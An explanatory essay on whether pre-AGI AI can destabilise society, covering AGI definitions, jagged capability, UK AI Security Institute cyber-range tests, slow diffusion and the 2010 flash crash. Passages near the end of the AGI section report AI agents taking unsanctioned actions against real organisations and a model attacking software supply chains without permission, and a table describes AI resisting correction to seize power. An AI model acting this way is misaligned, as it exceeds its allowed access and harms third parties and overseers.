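# Could AI destabilise society before artificial general intelligence exists?

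## What do "narrow", "general" and "destabilise" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as recognising faces, translating documents, pricing shares or writing code. Many of the best-known warnings about AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a later stage at which AI would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. If the danger starts only with AGI, governments can treat earlier systems as a matter of ordinary technology policy. Other researchers think weaker systems could throw labour markets, elections or public finances into disorder first. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they mean different things by AGI and partly because "destabilise" can refer to anything from translators losing work for a decade to the failure of a state.

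### The systems in between

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as trading shares, ranking posts on a social network or scoring benefit claims. General-purpose AI falls between narrow AI and AGI. It handles many kinds of task but has large gaps in ability compared with people. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are general-purpose. The same model can draft a contract, correct a program and explain a tax form, but it still fails at things most adults manage, so it does not clearly qualify as AGI. A near-AGI system is a general-purpose system so close to AGI that informed people disagree about whether it qualifies.

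Some AI systems are neither narrow nor AGI, so a system that falls short of AGI can still affect many areas of life. A chess program cannot do accountancy, but a language model can move between office jobs with a change of instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore replace the narrow/general split with five levels, grading AI agents by how many tasks they master and how varied those tasks are. They also caution that generality alone does not change a society. A technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt complementary inventions.

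### Three ways to define AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard because a system must outperform people across most of the economy, while most other definitions require it only to equal them. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sets out "Levels of AGI", objects that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. It adds that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so law or custom could keep a machine below the threshold long after it had the ability. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used an even more commercial test, AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues,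 2025) points out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. More recently, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift of emphasis from AGI towards the question of power in the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April.

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid. One axis is breadth (narrow or general) and the other is performance: "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). To be rated as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is Virtuoso but narrow. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI".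 They think "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions of AGI, but they place OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at "Virtuoso AGI", so a system could meet many of those definitions without meeting OpenAI's.

The grid proposed by Morris and colleagues does not fix the list of tasks, or the share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this approach yields no single threshold and leaves later revisions to the laboratory that wrote it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), criticise the grid for having only two settings for breadth. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid's levels, finds that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

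Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and count a system that scores 100% as AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores do not describe the models of late 2026.

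The total score is less reliable than its precision suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they say that the score does not directly predict automation. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to weighting all abilities equally and to testing a system only once, since an ability shown one day may be gone the next. As an illustration, Reynolds suggests weights of 14% for reasoning, 6% for speed and 7% for memory storage. Applying those weights to GPT-5's published results raises its score from 57% to about 64%, although the system itself is unchanged. The new weights also reduce the penalty for its missing memory, even though Reynolds regards memory as essential to general intelligence.

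Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who co-wrote the levels paper, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as developing a new scientific theory. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg proposes a test in which the system must first pass all the typical tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings must then search for months without finding a weak point. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

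Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. But he has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity, which most people could not do. So the two founders are forecasting different events under nearly the same name, and the length of the period "before AGI" depends on which event is meant. It may be little more than a year on Legg's minimal definition, but could last most of a decade on the full definition.

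### Where systems stood in December 2026

The strongest results are in mathematics. In ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, along with several other major results. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). AI has shown a similar reach in software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

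Memory was a much weaker point when Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025. The model could not store what it learned for later use. Developers commonly get round this by giving a model very long stretches of text, but Hendrycks and colleagues call that inefficient and expensive, and say it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Newer models may have narrowed the gap in the year since the test. Neither "narrow" nor "AGI" fits well for systems that help to settle a 167-year-old problem while people choose the questions and supply the first strategies. This unevenness is usually called jagged capability. These systems fall short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and whether they count as "Competent AGI" depends on which tasks go on the list. "Near-AGI system" is a fair name for the best of them.

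### Effect instead of ability

The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effect on society. The analyst Holden Karnofsky used it in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined it more measurably, as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and explicitly included narrow systems that do so.

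Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the term "transformative AI" too loose and split it into three grades. All three require practically irreversible change, which even a group with the will, knowledge and resources to try could not undo. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI is also extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress, as the industrial revolution did. This grade is closest to Karnofsky's original idea. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think wider use of then-existing surveillance technology could be narrowly transformative. They also think radical transformation is possible without human-level AI, because many separate services might together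 perform most economically relevant tasks. Both claims are about potential, and they concede that nobody can say in advance which grade a given system will reach.

The grades measure how much changes and for how long, which is a different matter from how much harm follows. Electricity remade daily life and left courts and elections standing. A disputed election might be over in a year and still do grave damage. A scale for harm has to look at institutions:

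| Step | What happens to institutions | An observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | They keep working while some groups suffer heavy losses | Unemployment stays high for years in certain occupations or towns, but the state pays benefits on time and elections go ahead |
| Destabilisation | Elections, markets, courts or public finances can no longer do their work reliably | Courts cannot settle who won an election, or a government cannot borrow enough to pay its bills |
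| Collapse | Several institutions fail together and do not recover without outside help or replacement | The state stops collecting taxes and paying its own employees across much of its territory |

Whether a disruption destabilises a country depends on more than the number of people hurt. A country with sound unemployment insurance might absorb the disruption of a million workers losing tasks or jobs to machines, while smaller losses could destabilise a country that funds its pensions from payroll taxes and is already deep in debt. Signs of destabilisation also do not identify AI as the cause, so evidence for an AI-driven crisis has to trace the steps from the AI system to the failed institution.

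### Necessity, order and magnitude

People who say that upheaval will or will not wait for AGI may be making any of three claims.

The necessity claim is that upheaval requires AGI. One clear case of a weaker system destabilising an institution would refute it. Few careful authors fully accept it. Morris and colleagues expect economic disruption and job displacement as structural risks at "Expert AGI". But they also list the disruption of established industries as a risk of AI used merely as a tool, a use they think narrow systems can support. They associate radicalisation and targeted manipulation with AI used as a consultant, well below full autonomy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reject the necessity claim outright, at least for large social change, which may or may not amount to destabilisation.

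The claim about order is that upheaval will come before AGI does. OpenAI's charter contains a mild version, expecting "broad societal impact before AGI", though that impact could be entirely benign. Someone can deny that upheaval requires AGI and still doubt that it will come first. Suppose today's systems could destabilise a labour market after fifteen years of diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through firms, agencies and households. If AGI arrives in three years, it will precede that upheaval. Genewein and colleagues argue that even if the best models stopped improving, cheap and widespread use of existing ones would reshape work, because the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This is a strong argument that upheaval doesn't require AGI, but a weaker one that upheaval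 will come first, since six years is longer than Legg or Hassabis expects to wait for AGI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also allow that a sudden advance could bring radical change without smaller shocks beforehand as a warning.

The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's definition sets the threshold so late that a great deal of economic upheaval would almost automatically count as "before AGI", while much less would count under Legg's minimal definition. Genewein and colleagues suspect that AI may bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single jump at AGI, in which case it would matter somewhat less whether destabilisation or AGI came first.

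Magnitude is the claim that the harm before AGI will be as severe as the harm AGI itself could cause. It is the hardest of the three claims to support. Morris and colleagues place most concerns about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels, and expect the risks below "Expert AGI" to stem more from human misuse and error. A case for acting early does not need the magnitude claim, since a country can suffer badly from a crisis that falls far short of extinction. But the claim affects how much a government should spend on the earlier danger compared with the later one, and evidence against necessity does little to establish it. If a trading program shut a stock exchange for a month, that would show that destabilisation does not require AGI, but it would be very weak evidence about whether the worst outcomes require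 it.

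## Why might upheaval not need general intelligence, and why might it?

Upheaval would require AGI only if some step towards it needed a system that can do nearly everything. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay from a publication that covers AI, argues that many serious dangers involve no such step. Someone who wants to do great harm needs a tool that is very good at one dangerous thing, whatever else it can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, because people and institutions change slowly. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the Transformer essay is mostly about what a few users could do with a dangerous ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about what happens as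 a whole economy adopts a technology.

### What harm depends on

An AI system can seriously damage a society only if four conditions hold. The system must be good at something harmful, and it must be cheap enough to use repeatedly. People must use it widely enough, which could mean millions of ordinary users or one group running thousands of copies. And the society must depend on whatever the system breaks or replaces.

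An AI does not need broad abilities to destabilise a society. A program that could only find faults in the control software of water-treatment plants could still leave a city without water. The same program would be harmless in a country whose engineers open and close the valves by hand. The danger therefore depends partly on how much a society relies on computers, and it can grow as more institutions come to rely on them, even if AI does not improve.

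AI that can do many different tasks makes the conditions for upheaval easier to meet. A developer can spread the cost of a general-purpose model over thousands of uses, which makes each use cheap. Hospitals, banks and tax offices may also all rely on the same model, so that one fault reaches all of them. Although narrow systems could in principle be enough to cause upheaval, they may therefore not be the most likely cause.

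Transformer gives two examples of harm that has already happened. Machine translation has upended the market for translators, and the flattering manner of OpenAI's GPT-4o may have played a significant part in several suicides. Both are serious, but neither comes close to stopping an institution from working. The essay accepts that such effects are not yet on the scale people have in mind when they debate catastrophe. It predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

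### Jagged capability

That prediction assumes that AI will stay uneven. Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued for this in an October 2025 talk, published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. AI does some tasks with ease but fails at others that seem to people about equally hard, and it is hard to predict which. Toner's examples include models that answered about half of a set of doctoral-level questions but struggled to identify whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude chose stock, set prices and made sales, but it did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss.

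Newer models may well pass these particular tests. Toner's reasons for expecting other gaps to last are more important than the examples.

Upheaval might need general intelligence because some work is hard to verify. Developers now improve models largely by letting them attempt problems and rewarding success, which requires a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. Mathematics and programming have such tests, but a business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong, which makes it hard to know which attempts to reward.

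Missing context is another obstacle. A programmer can paste code into a model as text. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown and has to know which of several awkward web portals to use, which guidance is out of date, and whom to ring for an exception. Most of this is unwritten, and a system built to handle it at Georgetown would probably be little use at another university.

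Some AI systems also face adversaries. People have strong reasons to trick an AI agent that a company lets the public talk to, or one that an army uses in the field, whereas nobody is trying to fool the AI a scientist uses for research.

Physical work is the most obvious gap in what AI can do, and Toner argues that this gap also affects jobs that look purely mental. An event planner can do most of the job online but does it better after walking round the venue. A senior laboratory scientist can give advice by video call, but that advice draws on decades of building and repairing equipment by hand.

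In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, still found that AI struggled with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completed others that people find hard. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute about AI depends on whether these gaps will close, and thinks they will. The blogger sees no task that AI could never learn, because if a model fails at something, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

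This may be right about where AI ends up, but Toner's main point still holds. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. She objects to reasoning that jumps to the end of a trend and ignores the time in between. Toner, who trained as a chemical engineer, compares that period to hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates. The temperature eventually evens out, but first the fluid breaks into violent swirls, with very hot and very cold patches side by side. Similarly, the order in which AI gains its abilities affects who loses out, who gains power and who can respond. Toner would rather ask how soon things will get "crazy" than how soon AGI will arrive.

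Gaps in ability also hold back some users far more than others. A firm that wants AI to run its payroll needs it to work nearly every time. Someone trying to break into a computer network may need it to work only once, and can often try again after a failure. A 30% success rate would be too low for payroll but might be enough for the intruder. AI with uneven abilities could therefore become dangerous when used by attackers well before it is dependable enough to transform ordinary business.

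### A test from cyber attack

AI is also suited to breaking into networks. An attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and most of the relevant context is already text on a computer, so two of Toner's obstacles largely don't apply.

The AI Security Institute measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

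The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the work took five months and involved the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to discover, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

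OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's range in all 12 runs, with no human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

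The test had important limits. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters because an alert team would have time to notice a 15-hour intrusion and cut it off, although the fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes. All 12 runs attacked the same network with the same setup error, so they are weak evidence about how often the model would get into a different company's network.

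Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, includes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is rapid progress, but neither model solved any of the challenges in the top "Elite" grade, which has the best-protected targets. GPT-6.2 Astra, which these figures don't cover, may do better.

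The safeguards offer less comfort if dangerous abilities soon spread beyond the companies that maintain them. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, including to remove the safeguards. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The institute warned that this did not predict whether open models would catch up with the most recent jumps in ability. If the pattern held, a company's own safeguards would provide only months of protection.

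These tests provide evidence about two of the four conditions for harm, ability and cost. At the median price, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. The tests provide much less evidence about the other two conditions, scale and dependence. Destabilising a country is much harder than taking over one simulated company. Attackers would have to stop something essential, such as payments or electricity, in many places at once and for longer than people could cope. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their weaknesses first. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

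### Broad systems short of AGI

GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model that also writes programs and answers science questions, and its skill at breaking into networks may depend on that breadth. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute sees cyber ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, without developers explicitly training for it. Forming a hypothesis, testing it and building a missing tool are general skills that are also useful to an intruder.

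GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber results count against the claim that dangerous ability requires AGI, but they give little support to the claim that a narrow tool would be enough. OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" for cyber risk if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition does not mention performance in any other field. OpenAI gave Astra this rating at its launch, and the AI Security Institute considers the rating supported by its results. Yet the model falls short of AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

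Someone with a looser definition of AGI could reply that GPT-6.2 Astra already qualifies, so the counterexample fails. That would preserve the claim that AGI is necessary for upheaval but lose most of what people meant by it, since they were usually picturing a more capable system that didn't exist yet. A better reply is that if dangerous skills grow out of general progress, they may appear only shortly before AGI, so the period in which society faces those skills without AGI could be brief.

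Biology is a clearer example of how narrow AI could be dangerous. Some models train only on proteins or other biological data, and Transformer argues that a malicious expert with such a model would not need AGI. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that removing selected data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that later training might undo it.

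### Bottlenecks and slow diffusion

The case for thinking that upheaval does need AGI, or something close to it, begins with the work that partial automation leaves behind. Suppose that drafting takes 30% of the time needed to get a building project approved, while consultation and official checks take the other 70%. AI that drafts instantly shortens the process by 30%. Better drafting AI after that shortens it no further. People still have to do the rest, and their work becomes the bottleneck. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report finding this repeatedly. Earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of a job that AI handles well, and the parts that hold everything up are slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. (How much protection this gives to workers is a separate matter, which depends on how quickly new tasks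 appear.)

Many people in the field expect a "drop-in remote worker", a system that could do everything a human employee does online without the employer having to reorganise anything. Below that level, disruption is limited because people fill the gaps and firms adapt slowly. A drop-in worker would remove both limits at once, so this reasoning implies that the major upheaval would come at AGI and not before. Toner doubts this order. She suspects that by the time such a worker exists, other uses of AI may already have transformed everything else, with the advantage going to new organisations built around AI.

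Narayanan and Kapoor doubt a sudden break for a different reason. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting that little will happen. They divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In this account, most advances in generative AI so far count as invention. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the theory's assumptions, quotes its forecast that the large economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

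People may also have access to a tool but make little use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their 2025 guide that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year before. Organisations can be even slower to adopt new technology. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

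These figures are old by the standards of AI, and the ChatGPT example partly counts against the slow view. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and a barrier that one software update could remove is poor evidence for a delay of decades. The barriers inside organisations look harder to remove. More recently, Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". This observation about how people fit AI into their lives agrees well with the slow view.

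Expert forecasts also imply a long delay between AI gaining an ability and organisations using it widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates three targets that people often confuse: what AI can do, how far organisations deploy it, and whether it transforms society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. This 69-year gap supports slow diffusion less strongly than its size suggests, because the date for full automation had moved 48 years closer since the previous survey, and rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Upheaval might also require much less than the automation of all work.

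Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits outside AI systems will slow AI's effects however capable the systems become. They apply this even to AI that improves its own design, though they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves such self-improvement. If they are right, the same limits will slow the effects of AGI too. Their argument is therefore a reason to expect any upheaval to be gradual, whichever kind of AI causes it, but it doesn't show that upheaval needs AGI.

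Slow adoption of AI also protects society much better against some harms than others. Mass unemployment from AI would require thousands of employers to adopt it, while an AI-assisted cyber attack requires only one group to do so, and the victims need not use AI themselves. Being slow may even make an institution more vulnerable to such an attack, because a hospital that takes years to install an AI tool may take just as long to replace old software that an intruder can exploit.

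Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can become superhuman in every domain that matters. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In chess, a machine's vast capacity for calculation gives it a decisive advantage. They think forecasting is different because much of the future depends on chance, and skilled teams with simple tools are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, answers that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability includes the tools people use, so better AI also improves the human performance it has to beat. That reply works where both sides have the tools, but it would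 be less reassuring to an ordinary voter or pensioner facing an AI-assisted persuader without them.

### People who stay in charge

A narrow tool usually leaves a person to decide how to use it, and that person can stop. Many decisions come between a new ability and its effects on society, and Narayanan and Kapoor see each one as a chance to prevent harm. For example, a doctor who let a chatbot make the decisions would face malpractice claims and professional codes, and regulators also control medical devices. Toner likewise expects combinations of people and AI to remain useful for a long time, because people make up for the machines' weaknesses.

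The protection depends on people noticing a problem and being able to act before the damage spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are bad at predicting problems. Most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots could harm some users' mental health, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote in 2025. They therefore recommend resilience over prediction. Resilience makes sense for harms that grow over years, because people have time to learn. It is less useful against an attack that takes hours, or against small losses that nobody connects until they have added up, and it does not help when the person in charge of the tool intends the harm.

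### Dangers that need general agents

Some dangers seem to need a general agent, meaning a system that can plan and act by itself across many domains. Others need only a system that is strong in one domain and a person willing to use it.

| Danger | Does it need a general agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer networks | Not AGI, though the most capable systems so far are general-purpose | One kind of skill is enough, and an attacker can often try again |
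| Propaganda and manipulation | No | A person can choose the aim and leave the persuading to the system |
| War between major powers | No | One military advance could make a country doubt that its nuclear deterrent would survive a first strike |
| Failure of a service that depends on one AI system | No | A single fault could stop it everywhere, although engineers can foresee this and keep backups |
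| Permanent rule by a small group | Partly | Surveillance tools help a ruler, but replacing soldiers, police and officials takes much broader AI |
| Most human work losing its value | Largely | People can go on earning wherever machines fall short |
| AI systems taking power from people | Apparently yes | A system would have to plan, gain resources and resist correction in many areas of life |

The danger of rule by a small group rises gradually as AI becomes able to do more kinds of tasks, with no obvious threshold at AGI. Even a dictator depends on thousands of people who could refuse an order. Whenever AI takes over some of the work of keeping control, the ruler needs fewer of them to cooperate. Economic inequality alone is less likely to become permanent while ordinary people keep their political power, because they can vote for redistribution.

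Loss of control is the danger most closely tied to AGI, and Transformer concedes that it relies on AGI. An agent that excelled at only one thing would struggle to evade determined people for long, since they could attack it wherever it was weak. Smaller failures of control have already occurred without AGI. In 2026 the AI Security Institute discovered during a routine cyber test that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra also attacked the software supply chain, meaning software that other organisations rely on, without permission and more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But the institute detected the real incident and was able to respond, and a system would need much broader abilities to stop people from correcting it.

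## What have specialised algorithms already done to markets, governments and public debate?

Trading programs, automated benefit checks and the algorithms that order social media feeds are narrow systems that cannot do each other's tasks. Each has contributed to a serious public failure, so they offer the best historical evidence on whether AI can cause upheaval without general intelligence. But human decisions and laws also contributed to the damage in every case, and the algorithm's share is hard to separate.

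### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because investors were worried about Greece's finances. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned, and it used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

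That rule works well if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written jointly by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. These firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

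By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3.08 p.m. they were almost back to their level before the drop.

The selling had meanwhile spread to ordinary shares, because traders who bought cheap E-minis sold the matching shares to lock in a profit. Schapiro (2010) told the US Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes. At its lowest, it was 9.16% below the previous day's close. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day down 3.2%. One share opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC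 bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*, the crash briefly erased $862 billion.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used confidential records of every E-mini trade to compare the day of the crash with the three days before it. Among more than 15,000 accounts, it identified 16 high-frequency traders, who were responsible for about a third of normal trading. The relationship between prices and these traders' buying and selling did not significantly change as the market fell. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sell order for 75,000. An earlier draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their response to the selling made it worse.

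The programs mostly did what their designers intended, and the market failed anyway. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed "no one culprit" and pointed to nervous markets and a shortage of buyers before the big order arrived. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with using a program to place large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. The fund's program followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so the crash is strong evidence about interactions between fast automated systems but weaker evidence about modern AI.

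Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that for 20 minutes the markets "failed to live up to their essential price discovery function". This was destabilisation on the severity scale, since a market could not function reliably, but it was so brief that it did less lasting harm than many disruptions. The crash was easy to reverse. The companies behind the shares had not changed, so buyers had good reason to return once they had time to look, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades in 326 securities.

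### The safeguards added afterwards

The crash had not set off the existing market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading after a large fall, because the lowest trigger was a 10% drop in the Dow. Regulators lowered the triggers and added protection for individual shares. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the main changes:

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single-share pause (from June 2010) | Trading in a share stops for five minutes after a sharp move within five minutes |
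| "Limit up-limit down" (from 2013, replacing the single-share pause) | Nobody can trade a share outside a band around its average price over the past five minutes; if the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt (revised in 2013) | A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day; a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day |

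The SEC (2010) also banned "stub quotes", which had made the one-cent trades possible. Dealers posted these offers at absurd prices only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price.

The new rules have worked unevenly. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% halt stopped American trading on four days, and the market reopened each time. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent opening set off nearly 1,300 pauses in individual securities, most of them funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to price the funds because they could not trade them normally. A circuit breaker helps if traders can use the pause to work out what securities are worth.

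### Trading programs that behave alike

In 2010 the trading programs followed different rules, but their combined effect was still harmful. Regulators now worry about a simpler failure, in which many firms rely on a few similar AI models that lead them all to sell at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* notes that firms' collective behaviour can create risks even where supervisors have dealt well with the risks at each firm.

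Officials have so far described this as a danger to prepare for. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026 Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, told Parliament much the same about generative and agentic AI, but added that the risks might grow rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In June she discussed "kill switches" that could stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research (*Agents of change*, 2026). In November Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents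 could amplify market stress*, 2026).

This reassurance rests on thin data. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions for its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Most collected some data on who was using AI, but few collected any on whether AI was making firms trade alike. Regulators could therefore miss a build-up of similar strategies until a day of heavy losses revealed it.

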